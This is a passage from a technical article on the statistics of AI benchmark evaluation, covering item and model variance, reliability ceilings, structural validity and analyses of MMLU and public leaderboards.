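to minimize. Setting the derivative with respect to $I$ to zero gives $I^2 = N\sigma^2_{\text{item}}/\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$. Dividing both sides by $N = MI$ gives the allocation rule

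$$\frac{I}{M} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}$$

The ratio of items to models should equal the ratio of item variance to model variance. For the invented benchmark that ratio is 6, so the best way to collect 1,000 answers is to have about 13 models answer about 77 items each. Models and items then contribute equally to the error.

| Models | Items | Variance of the overall mean | Standard error |
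|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.00527 | 7.3 points |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00245 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00175 | 4.2 points |
| 13 | 77 | 0.00170 | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 50 | 0.00185 | 4.3 points |

Precision changes little near the best ratio of items to models, so a rough estimate of the variance ratio is good enough. Large departures from the best ratio reduce precision much more, and in practice they nearly always come from using too few models. A study that tests five models on 1,000 items has 200 times as many items as models, which would be the best ratio only if the variance across items were 200 times the variance across models.

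The rule assumes that cost depends only on the number of answers. If the main costs are writing each item, at a price $c_{\text{item}}$, and setting up each model, at a price $c_{\text{model}}$, the same method gives

$$\frac{I}{M} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{model}}}{c_{\text{item}}}}$$

when the small last term is left out. With equal prices the invented benchmark should have 2.4 items per model. If an expert-written item costs four times as much as adding a model, it should have 1.2. Both versions also assume that the models are unrelated.

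More models cannot make up for a poor sample of items either. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, prove this for benchmark compression, in which evaluators estimate scores on a full benchmark from a subset of its items. A subset that happens to be easy raises the scores of nearly all models together. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$ across items, the standard deviation of this shared shift is proportional to

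$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

As $M$ grows, the expression approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ rather than zero. In the invented benchmark, $\rho$ is 0.06 / 0.21, or 0.29, so going from ten models to an unlimited number would reduce the shift by only 11%. Ling and colleagues attribute the correlation to shared architectures, overlapping training data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Some of the correlation would exist anyway, because some items are harder than others.

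### The effect of a condition

Many studies measure how a condition changes performance, such as whether models do worse on chemistry than on biology. The two conditions use different items, so item difficulty does not cancel out of the comparison. With 20 items in each subject, an item variance of 0.06 alone gives the difference in scores a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.06/20}$, or 7.7 points, however many models are tested.

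Psychologists call the failure to allow for variation between items the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, a name from Herbert Clark's 1973 paper. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment behind it, which Clark took from Coleman (1964). Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks a set of nouns and a set of verbs at random, tests many people, and finds that nouns are easier. Another picks different words and finds that verbs are easier. Both results are statistically significant and true of the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people makes the problem worse, because it measures the accidental difference between the chosen words more precisely.

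A better design puts the same items to the models under both conditions, for example with and without a user who insists on a wrong answer. Difficulty then cancels, but the effect of the condition may itself differ between models and between items. If its variance is $\tau^2_{\text{model}}$ across models and $\tau^2_{\text{item}}$ across items, the estimated average effect has a variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\tau^2_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{\tau^2_{\text{rem}}}{MI}$$

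Having few models limits statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Suppose a condition lowers scores by 6 points on average, and the drop has a standard deviation of 6 points across models. With 4 models and unlimited items, the standard error is 3 points and the power is at most 52%. With 16 models, the limit rises to 98%. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny worked out the corresponding result for psychology in papers published in 2012 and 2014. In psychology studies, the words or pictures are usually scarcer than the people, while in AI evaluations the models are more often scarcer than the items.

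*DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models' performance differs between languages, shows how an average over a few models can mislead. It covers 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. One of its predictors is fertility, the number of pieces a model's tokenizer splits a word into. Tokenizers from different model families put different languages at a disadvantage, so *DEPART* estimates a separate fertility effect for each model. A single pooled effect was near zero because the effect was positive for some models and negative for others. With only seven models, it remains very uncertain how much the effect varies among models in general.

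Ball and colleagues provide an early example of the fallacy in AI. They asked GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, to count how often a word appeared in a list made up of two words in random order. They changed the wording of the question, the words in the list, or the share of the list that the target word made up, and ran 500 trials with newly generated lists for each condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

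| List length | Original question | Reworded question | "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of "mango" and "peach" | Target word makes up 70% of the list instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |

Just moving the list to the front of the question raised accuracy by 28 points for lists of 20 words. The usual margin of error for 500 trials is at most 4.4 points, but it covers only the choice of lists, so Ball and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the real uncertainty. The effects also depended on one another. A larger share of the target word lowered accuracy for lists of 10 and 20 words but raised it for lists of 30.

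If the two wordings are a random sample of ways to ask the question, GPT-4's average accuracy across wordings at length 20 is about 62%, with a standard error of 14 points. Two wordings give only a crude estimate of that standard error, but testing another 10,000 lists would not reduce the error. The study is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. It also tested only one model, so we can't infer from it how sensitive language models in general were to wording, even in 2024.

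### Error that no number of items removes

The counting study is an instance of a general limit. Suppose a judge scores the answers, and each judge favours some models over others. Call the variance of this model-by-judge interaction $\sigma^2_{mj}$. With $I$ items and $J$ judges, the error variance that affects rankings is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mij,e}}{IJ}$$

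where $\sigma^2_{mi}$ is the model-by-item interaction and $\sigma^2_{mij,e}$ combines the three-way interaction with the run noise. As the number of items grows, the first and last terms shrink to zero. With a single judge the middle term stays at its full size, and the relative reliability can never exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{mj}}$$

Suppose $\sigma^2_{mj}$ is 0.002, a fifth of the model variance in the invented benchmark, and the other two components still add up to 0.15. With one judge, the relative reliability is 0.74 for 100 items and 0.82 for 1,000, and it cannot exceed 0.83 however many items are added. Five judges on the original 100 items would give at least 0.84. With one judge, adding items also cannot reduce the standard error of the difference between two models below $\sqrt{2 \times 0.002}$, or 6.3 points, which is more than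 the 5.5 points that came from sampling 100 items. The maximum absolute reliability is lower still, because a judge who is lenient towards all models also shifts the scores.

An evaluator needs a second judge to see the problem in the data. With only one, a model that the judge favours gets higher scores on all items, exactly as a better model would. The analysis therefore includes $\sigma^2_{mj}$ in the model variance and gives a relative reliability of 0.012 / 0.0135, or 0.89, when the true value is 0.74. As the evaluator adds items, the reported figure approaches 1 while the true one approaches 0.83.

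The derivation holds for any facet that interacts with models and has only one sampled value. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy and colleagues found ceilings of this kind for scaffolds. The wording of an item can also create one, which is the argument for using paraphrases.

Topics can limit the value of new items in a similar way. A model that is unusually weak at geometry will miss more geometry items than its overall level predicts, so its errors on those items are not independent. If the average correlation between a model's unexplained errors on two items is $r$, then $n$ items carry as much information about its ability as

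$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

unrelated items. With $r = 0.01$, 100 items are worth about 50, and no number of items is worth more than 100. The correlation matters even when it looks negligible, because it applies to every pair of items. With $r = 0.001$, 1,000 items lose half of their value.

A correlation this small is hard to measure on a new benchmark. If the pairs of items gave independent estimates, the standard error of $r$ would be about $\sqrt{2}/(n\sqrt{M})$. With 200 items and 50 models that is 0.001, so the evaluator could not distinguish a benchmark whose information levels off at 1,000 unrelated items from one with no limit. Spreading new items over more topics is therefore a sensible precaution. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has 14,042 items in 57 subjects. Paquin and Jain (2026) note in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* that items in a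 subject share their topic, source and format, and judge that the effective number of items in their analysis of difficulty is closer to 57.

### What extra models add

Extra models do not make an existing model's score more precise, but they do help the evaluator learn about the items. The average score on an item over $M$ models estimates its difficulty, and the reliability of these averages mirrors the formula for ranking models:

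$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rem}}/M}$$

Item dominance is an advantage here, because widely spread difficulties are easy to put in order. With the invented components, 23 models give a reliability of 0.90 and 48 give 0.95. Repeated runs lower only the part of the remainder that comes from run noise. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) also notes that querying one model many times reduces noise but adds no independent respondents. When the probability a model assigns to the correct option is available, it gives more information than a right-or-wrong answer. In the paper's simulations, models with such probabilities improved the estimates of item parameters more efficiently than models with right-or-wrong answers.

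Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, conclude that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates. They chose models of widely different strength, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and fitted a Rasch model to each of 21 non-agentic benchmarks. When they left out one model at a time and re-estimated the difficulties, the average correlation with the original estimates was at least 0.97 on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91.

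This is a weak test, because the two panels in each comparison share 11 models. Even if all items were equally difficult and their averages differed only because of noise, an average over 12 models would still correlate at about $\sqrt{11/12}$, or 0.96, with an average over 11 of them. With the invented components, leaving out one model gives a correlation of 0.99, while two separate panels of 12 models would correlate at only 0.83. Sun and colleagues ran each item between 4 and 32 times, so their difficulty estimates are probably more reliable than that. If the remainder splits into 0.03 for interaction and 0.12 for run noise, as before, two separate panels with eight runs per item would correlate at 0.94.

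Paquin and Jain report a stronger test on 1,000 open-weight models. They randomly divided the models into two groups of 500 and estimated the difficulty of every MMLU item in each group. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. If the error shrinks in proportion to the number of models, this implies a reliability of about 0.75 for 12 models and 0.90 for 36. However, the 1,000 models include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. Paquin and Jain consider this overlap harmless for estimating item difficulty, which is true if the aim is to describe that population of models. But both groups contain close relatives of the same models, so a quirk of one large family would affect both sets of estimates and be mistaken for item difficulty. Different items might be hard for a new family.

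More complex statistical models of the items need many more AI models. Sun and colleagues also tried versions that let items differ in how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones. The simpler version balanced fit and complexity better on 21 of 25 benchmarks, and on the other four the complex version did not produce trustworthy estimates. Versions with two or three abilities mostly failed to converge. Even several hundred AI models may be too few. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found a severe misfit in the calibration behind tinyBenchmarks, a method that estimates benchmark scores from a small number of items. It attributed the misfit to estimating up to 15 abilities from only 395 AI models. That paper proposes a competing method, but a shortage of AI models is a plausible cause.

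Good difficulty estimates help an evaluator decide which items to add. The reliability formulas assume that new items resemble the old ones, but a benchmark sometimes needs different ones. Sun and colleagues prove that if a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, a model can improve throughout that range without its score changing. More runs cannot reveal the improvement. One item in the gap would help more than many at levels the benchmark already covers.

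Extra models can also help an evaluator choose a smaller set of items. Ling and colleagues draw several random subsets from a larger pool of items, run a few inexpensive "probe" models on the whole pool, and keep the subset on which the probes' scores best match their scores on the pool. On 44 text benchmarks, keeping 20% of the items this way gave an average error of 1.73 points, against 2.11 for a single random subset. On 10 agent benchmarks, the average error was 3.14 points, against 3.65. Choosing the subset with probes reduces the shift that a bad subset causes in all models' scores, which testing more models on that subset would not remove. These errors are relative to the full benchmark, so they exclude any error in how the full benchmark samples its domain.

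Estimating model variance takes more models than estimating difficulty does. If model effects follow a normal distribution, the relative standard error of the estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rem}}/I}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}$$

For the invented benchmark with 100 items, this is 54% for 10 models, 23% for 50 and 12% for 200. Doubling the items would lower the figure for 10 models only to 51%. To tell whether items vary three times or ten times as much as models, an evaluator therefore needs at least several dozen unrelated models, which few studies have.

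## What item dominance says about a benchmark's structural validity

Variance components can serve as a quick check on whether a benchmark measures what it is named for. If it measures a property of models, differences between models should account for a good part of the variation in its scores. When items account for most of the variation instead, the scores seem to reflect the questions more than the models. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the model share of score variance as a measure of reliability, on similar reasoning. The check assumes that models are the object of measurement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that some earlier studies of language model evaluation took the item as the object, which suits questions about annotation quality and makes item variance the signal.

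*Measure what Matters* (2025) reports a case that fails the check badly. AI personas took a situational judgment test, which asks what the test-taker would do in a described scenario. Scenarios accounted for 39% of the variance in responses and personas for just under 4%, a ratio of about 10 to 1. The paper treats the personas' share as a lower bound and does not conclude that the test failed to measure them, because the remaining 57% probably includes consistent differences in how particular personas respond to particular scenarios.

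### What structural validity requires

The psychologist Jane Loevinger introduced the structural component of validity in 1957. She asked whether a test's items relate to each other in the same way as other signs of the same trait do. Samuel Messick later made structure one of several aspects of validity and stressed that the scoring should fit that structure. A single total score fits if all the items reflect one attribute, but the test should report two scores if they reflect two.

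A benchmark could have a clean structure and still measure the wrong attribute, so other aspects of validity need evidence from outside the test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which draws on Messick's work, examines whether 56 benchmarks agree with others said to measure the same thing and differ from those said to measure something else.

Loevinger and Messick were both concerned with relations between items, and item variance is a poor guide to these. Suppose every model's score on item $i$ shifts by a constant $c_i$ because the item becomes easier or harder. The covariance between two items, which measures how far the models that do well on one also do well on the other, stays the same:

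$$\operatorname{Cov}_m(X_{mi} + c_i,\; X_{mj} + c_j) = \operatorname{Cov}_m(X_{mi},\; X_{mj})$$

The shifts can make item variance any size without changing any relation between items. This holds less exactly for right-or-wrong answers, because difficulty limits how strongly two items can correlate. An item that 95% of models solve cannot have a correlation above 0.23 with an item that half of them solve, even if both depend on exactly the same skill.

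### One ability with a ratio of 16 to 1

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 items that all test a single ability. The log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty, with no interaction. Difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 and abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5, so item variance is 4 and model variance is 0.25, a ratio of 16 to 1. Models account for only about 2% of the variance in single right-or-wrong answers.

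The structure is what a total score requires. No model has special strengths or weaknesses, and a second ability would add nothing to the predictions. The total score ranks the models fairly well, with a relative reliability of 0.79. About 240 items would raise it to 0.90.

The wide spread of difficulty reduces the benchmark's precision, because many items are too easy or too hard to tell these models apart. If all 100 items had average difficulty, the reliability would be 0.86. The spread does not affect what the benchmark measures.

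### Two skills with no item variance

Suppose 50 items need knowledge of chemistry and 50 need knowledge of law. The two skills are unrelated across models, each has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and all items are equally difficult on average. Item variance is zero, so the benchmark passes the check by the widest possible margin.

A benchmark's total score can be misleading when it combines separate abilities. On a benchmark with equal numbers of chemistry and law items, a model that is 1.5 units above average in chemistry and 1.5 below average in law solves 82% of the chemistry items and 18% of the law items. A model that is average in both subjects solves half of each. Both models score 50%, so someone who needs help with chemistry could not tell from the total which to choose.

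A model's overall level is the average of its two skills and has a variance of 0.5. The interaction is half the difference between the skills and also has a variance of 0.5. The table compares this benchmark with the one-ability benchmark.

| | One ability | Two unrelated skills |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance (log-odds) | 4 | 0 |
| Model variance (log-odds) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Interaction variance (log-odds) | 0 | 0.5 |
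| Cronbach's alpha, 100 items | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between chemistry half and law half | 0.65 | 0 |

The last row's entry for the one-ability benchmark holds if its items also divide evenly between the two subjects. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability that depends on how strongly items vary together, is higher here for the benchmark with the worse structure. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a high alpha doesn't show that a test measures only one thing. The two-skill benchmark is consistent, because another 50 chemistry items and 50 law items would give similar totals, but its flaw is that it adds the two halves together.

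### Why items come to dominate

Benchmark designers often want a wide spread of difficulty because a test for both weak and strong models needs some items near each model's level. The spread also keeps the benchmark useful as models improve. Sun and colleagues measure how far a benchmark's item difficulties depart from an even spread. A benchmark with a nearly even spread would have large item variance by design.

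Items also dominate when the models are too similar, as when a developer compares several versions of one model or a leaderboard lists only the current leaders. Model variance is then small regardless of the items, a problem psychometricians call range restriction.

Mixed content can also reduce model variance when strength in one skill offsets weakness in another. If two skills each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ across models, and each skill drives half the items, the variance of the models' overall levels is $(1+\rho)/2$. With a correlation of −0.8, it is only 0.1, so modest differences in item difficulty are enough to dominate. WildJailbreak, which contains harmful prompts that a model should refuse and harmless prompts that it should answer, may be an example. Ai2, a research institute that builds open language models, found that results on the harmful prompts are tied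 more closely to safety and results on the harmless ones to general reasoning. A model that refuses almost everything could do well on the harmful prompts and badly on the harmless ones, and its average score would not show either result.

Faulty items are the remaining cause. Suppose every model solves every sound item 80% of the time, but 10 of the 100 items have a wrong answer key and every model scores zero on them. Those ten items alone create an item variance of about 0.058, nearly six times the model variance of 0.01 in the invented benchmark used earlier for decision studies.

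### Evidence that tells the causes apart

The ratio of item variance to model variance can be the same for all four causes. Other features of the score table differ.

| Cause of item dominance | Interaction | Dimensions | Item discrimination | Halves split by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty spread by design | Small | One | Mostly positive | Agree |
| Narrow set of models | May be large relative to model variance | Hard to determine | Low, but higher among more varied models | Agree weakly, and better among more varied models |
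| Mixed content | Large | Two or more | Clearer within a topic than against the total | Disagree |
| Faulty items | Concentrated in a few items | Usually one main dimension | Near zero or negative for the faulty items | Mostly agree |

The size of the model-item interaction alone doesn't show whether the models differ in a second skill or merely have unrelated quirks, even when the analyst measures the interaction in log-odds and removes run-to-run noise. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests hiding the results for some model-item pairs and predicting them from the rest. If the models differ in a second skill, accounting for it improves these predictions, because a model's other answers indicate how much of that skill it has.

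*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) ran such a test on a safety benchmark after removing its copyright items. It compared a statistical model with a single dimension to one with separate dimensions for standard and contextual items. Both let items differ in difficulty and discrimination. The two-dimensional model predicted hidden answers better in all five splits of the data, with an average log-loss (a penalty for poor predictions) of 0.278 against 0.293. This means it typically gave the answer that occurred a probability of about 76%, compared with 75% for the one-dimensional model. The second dimension appears to be real, but the one-dimensional model predicts answers almost as well. Researchers have also looked for dimensions across collections of benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three main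 factors across eight safety benchmarks.

Item dominance can distort an ordinary factor analysis. An item that 95% of models solve and an item that 5% solve can have a correlation of at most about 0.05, while two items that 95% solve can correlate perfectly. Easy items may therefore cluster together and look like a separate dimension. A logistic model that gives each item its own difficulty mostly avoids this problem.

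Item discrimination is how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. A simple estimate is the correlation between the item's score and the score on the rest of the benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 for one MMLU item and values near zero or below for two others. On those two, some models that did well elsewhere did worse than weaker models. A wrong answer key can produce this pattern, because strong models lose the point for answering correctly. The paper's estimates for 1,000 items of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, stayed fairly stable when it left out one developer's models at a time from a pool of 122.

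Low discrimination is a reason to inspect an item, but the item may be sound. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses correlations to find faulty items, cautions that a low value may reflect varied content and that very easy and very hard items cannot reach high values. A good law item in a benchmark of mostly chemistry items would look poor by this measure. Deleting it would make the benchmark more consistent by narrowing what it covers.

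Agreement between halves is informative only if the halves differ in content. In the two-skill benchmark, halves that each contain 25 chemistry items and 25 law items correlate at 0.84, even though the correlation between the chemistry half and the law half is zero. Noise also lowers correlations between short halves, as the 0.65 for the one-ability benchmark shows, so the analyst should correct for it before concluding that the halves measure different things.

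### An audit of MMLU

Paquin and Jain applied several of these methods to MMLU. They fitted an item response model, with a difficulty and a discrimination for each item, to the answers of their 1,000 open-weight models. The standard deviation was 2.24 for item difficulty and 1.03 for model ability, which makes item variance about 4.7 times model variance. The models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, so a narrow set of models does not explain the difference.

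Differences between subjects explain only about 14% of the variance in item difficulty, so most of it lies within subjects. Faulty items probably account for some of the variance, since an earlier review put MMLU's label error rate at 6.49%.

To test for more than one dimension, Paquin and Jain estimated two abilities for each model, one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one for the remaining subjects. The estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.965, and the data clearly ruled out a correlation of 1. Using two abilities also raised the log-likelihood of hidden answers by 243.6, but there were about 700,000 hidden answers, so the gain was only about 0.0003 per answer. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found a gain about 40 times as large from separating its two kinds of items.

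With this much data, even a trivial departure from a single ability can be statistically significant. For 83.5% of the models, the standardized STEM and non-STEM abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, but Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher. The total score therefore describes most of these models well and a few of them poorly. The audit tested only one division of the subjects, so another grouping might separate the models more.

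Paquin and Jain draw a stronger conclusion, that MMLU's total score mainly measures factual retrieval and gives too little weight to reasoning. They base it partly on nine features of the question text, such as the density of named entities, which together explain less than 4% of the variance in difficulty. They also compared each feature's effect in STEM items with its effect in other items, and only the difference for named entities passed their strictest test. These results are weak evidence for that conclusion.

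Paquin and Jain also warn that picking the top 50 models by total score would miss 22% of those that a STEM ranking would choose. A comparison that grouped whole subjects at random gave a similar figure, 22.4%. They acknowledge that this displacement is largely due to the smaller number of STEM items, and they do not offer it as independent evidence of two separate abilities.

### The same items with different models

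Item variance and model variance both depend on which models are tested. If the abilities in the one-ability benchmark had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, the ratio of item variance to model variance would fall from 16 to 1 with the same items. For MMLU, testing models with half the spread in ability would raise the ratio from 4.7 to about 19. A published ratio therefore describes a benchmark and a particular set of models, not the benchmark alone.

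Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Benchmarks?* how strongly the choice of models can affect the variance between models. They collected right-or-wrong answers from 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond. They included four weaker models because a test of strong models alone might hide differences between items. The variance of the models' average scores was 0.0434 with the weaker models (a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points) and 0.0010 without them (about 3 points).

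The items that discriminated best across all the models separated weak models from strong ones but did not help distinguish the strong models from each other. On the 1,000 most discriminating items, the variance in scores was 0.1805 with the weak models included and zero to four decimal places without them. Zhou and colleagues also selected 1,000 items by Fisher information, which is highest for items that are most informative at a given level of ability. On those items, the strong models' scores had a variance of 0.0030, three times that on the full set of items.

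This selection also brought the ranking of the strong models closer to one derived from human preferences. Kendall's τ between the two rankings (1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.90, compared with 0.24 when all 41,871 items were used. Both values are consistent with a comparison of only seven models, in which 20 of the 21 pairs were in the same order with the selected items and 13 with the full set. The result supports choosing items at the right level, but seven models are too few to show how large the benefit would be for others.

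The study's difficulty estimates suggest the same shortage of suitable items. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0. Some hard benchmarks also discriminated poorly between models. Of the 11 benchmarks, TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, ranked first for average difficulty but tenth for discrimination, and GPQA-Diamond ranked third for difficulty but last for discrimination. Both also ranked near the bottom for "feasibility", the highest success rate that even a very able model could reach on an item. Zhou and colleagues take low feasibility as a sign of badly specified questions.

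The data are too sparse to judge individual items in this way, because each item has four estimated parameters but only 12 right-or-wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by re-estimating the parameters on random subsets of items, which gave correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the full results. They used the same 12 models each time, so the check doesn't show whether other models would give similar values.

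Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, varied the models by testing six benchmarks with three sets of six models. Each model answered each item 20 times. They ordered the models in each set by overall performance on the benchmark and checked whether success on each item rose in the same order. They flagged an item for review when weaker models beat stronger ones on it by more than chance would easily explain. The table gives the percentage of items flagged on four of the benchmarks.

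| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Models from several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

The method is designed to flag at most 5% of sound items by chance, so the rates of about 4% for the Qwen2.5 models don't indicate a problem. On the same GSM8K items, the rate is seven times higher for models from mixed families. Models from one family may differ mainly in size and share most of their strengths, while models from different families can be good at different items. A flag therefore indicates a model-by-item interaction whose cause still needs investigation. When Hu and colleagues inspected flagged items, they found wrong reference answers, duplicate options and a scoring error in their own processing, but they present only one illustrative case for each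 benchmark.

GPQA's rates are high for all three sets, which makes it a stronger candidate for review. But the high rates could come from faulty questions or from real differences in which sciences the models know best. PopQA, a test of factual recall, shows another effect of the model set. For 62% of its items, the fitted success rate did not rise from the weakest Qwen3 model to the strongest.

Items selected with one set of models may also work less well for another. On MATH, Hu and colleagues chose 100 items using the Qwen3 models and recovered the full benchmark's ranking of those models exactly. When they chose the items using either of the other sets of models, the agreement (again measured by Kendall's τ) fell to 0.75 or less.

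Range restriction can also hide relations between different measures. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares how language models describe themselves with how they behave. To detect range restriction, it checks how much of each scale the models use and how many results fall at its ends, and it reports the share of variance between models. A weak correlation is hard to interpret without these figures, because it could mean that the measures are unrelated or that the models barely differ.

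### What the check is good for

The ratio is easy to compute because it needs only a table with one answer per model and item. A very small model share is also a useful warning that the benchmark may barely separate the models of interest, as with Zhou and colleagues' strong models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 3 points.

A ranking can be reliable or unreliable when the warning applies, because reliability depends on the number of items and the ratio doesn't. The one-ability benchmark has a ratio of 16 to 1 at any length, but its relative reliability rises from 0.27 with 10 items to 0.97 with 1,000.

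*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a case where a low model share indicated a real problem. The study examines probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the reported number, and the relative reliability was 0.018. The largest problem was an interaction between the models and the wrappers (the text placed around each item), which was 13.4 times as large as the model-by-item interaction. Unlimited items would have raised the reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would have raised it to 0.541.

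## Evidence from existing capability leaderboards

Public leaderboards already hold the scores of many models on many items, so researchers can estimate variance components from them without paying for new evaluations. But nobody designed leaderboards for this purpose. Most record one attempt per item, some analyses use only benchmark averages, and the tables include only the combinations of models and items that somebody happened to run.

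### An early attempt to reduce noise with item statistics

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 benchmarks and more than 280 models, 210 of which were checkpoints from ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. It concluded that statistics about individual items did little to make scores less noisy. Removing up to 20% of the items, starting with those that discriminated least between models, lowered the standard error modestly but also shifted the scores. Items that separated weaker models often failed to separate the 14 strongest. The paper did not split the variance between items and models.

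Madaan and colleagues also tried 100-item subsets that other researchers had chosen with item response theory. With these subsets, the standard deviation of scores across seeds rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points on HellaSwag (sentence completion), from 0.80 to 1.80 on ARC-C (school science) and from 0.41 to 1.16 on GSM8K.

Much of this increase comes from using fewer items rather than from a failure of the theory. HellaSwag has 10,042 items, so cutting it to 100 random items would multiply any item-level noise by ten and could raise 0.21 to about 2.1. The same calculation gives at most 2.7 for ARC-C and 1.5 for GSM8K. The experiment shows that 100 selected items cannot replace thousands when the models are very similar, but it doesn't show that the selected items were worse than 100 random ones.

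### Benchmark differences on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues decomposed raw scores from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each observation was one model's score on one of six benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), MATH (mathematics), MuSR (multi-step "soft" reasoning), and three broader sets of hard questions (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and MMLU-Pro). The other facets were the model's architecture, contributor and deployment type, such as chat model or merger of existing models. The table sums the interaction terms in two groups.

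| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Deployment type | 2% |
| Interactions among contributor, architecture and deployment type | 12% |
| Interactions with the benchmark | 15% |
| Residual | 15% |

Benchmarks are the largest source of variance, and their 43% share reflects how much harder some benchmarks are than others. It doesn't measure how much items differ in difficulty within a benchmark, because each score averages hundreds or thousands of answers and those differences mostly average out.

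The analysis also has no term for the individual model. The three descriptions of a model and their interactions account for 27% of the variance. Consistent differences between models that share all three descriptions are counted in the residual, so model variance is probably between 27% and 42% of the total. That is a little below the benchmark share, but six benchmarks are too few to establish which share is larger. If benchmark effects are normally distributed, the relative standard error of their variance is at least $\sqrt{2/5}$, or 63%.

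Hardy and colleagues use "contributor" as a label for a model's origin, which combines training data, computing resources, tuning methods and missing documentation. The contributor share is larger than the architecture share, but it does not measure the skill of the people who uploaded the models.

In a separate analysis of answers to individual items, Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of items and compared six possible structures. They preferred the one with a general ability and a specific ability for each benchmark, but pairs of items were still more closely related than it predicted. The more flexible structures also fit well when the researchers randomly reassigned items to benchmarks, so benchmark labels explain only part of how items cluster. Correlations that the preferred structure leaves unexplained reduce the value of adding items, as the earlier calculation with an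 average correlation of 0.001 showed.

Ranking the models by general ability instead of leaderboard score largely preserved the overall order (rank correlation 0.86). About 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues take this as evidence that noise strongly affects the top of the leaderboard. But part of the change probably comes from ranking by a different quantity. They estimate that models using a chat template were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval and 0.22 units lower on general ability. A model unusually good at following instructions can therefore deserve a high average score and still drop in a ranking by general ability.

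### Run-to-run variation in reasoning and voice benchmarks

Neither of these studies can show how much a model's answers change when the same evaluation is repeated. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) collected new data to measure this. It tested 10 reasoning strategies with one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and tested 12 models with plain prompts. Each combination ran 30 times on six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets.

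They then divided the variance in item-level scores in a fixed order, first between benchmarks and systems, then items, then repeated runs. The largest sources were item difficulty, the interaction between systems and benchmarks, and the interaction between systems and items. The interactions mean that systems differed in which benchmarks and items they did well on. Overall differences between systems contributed less.

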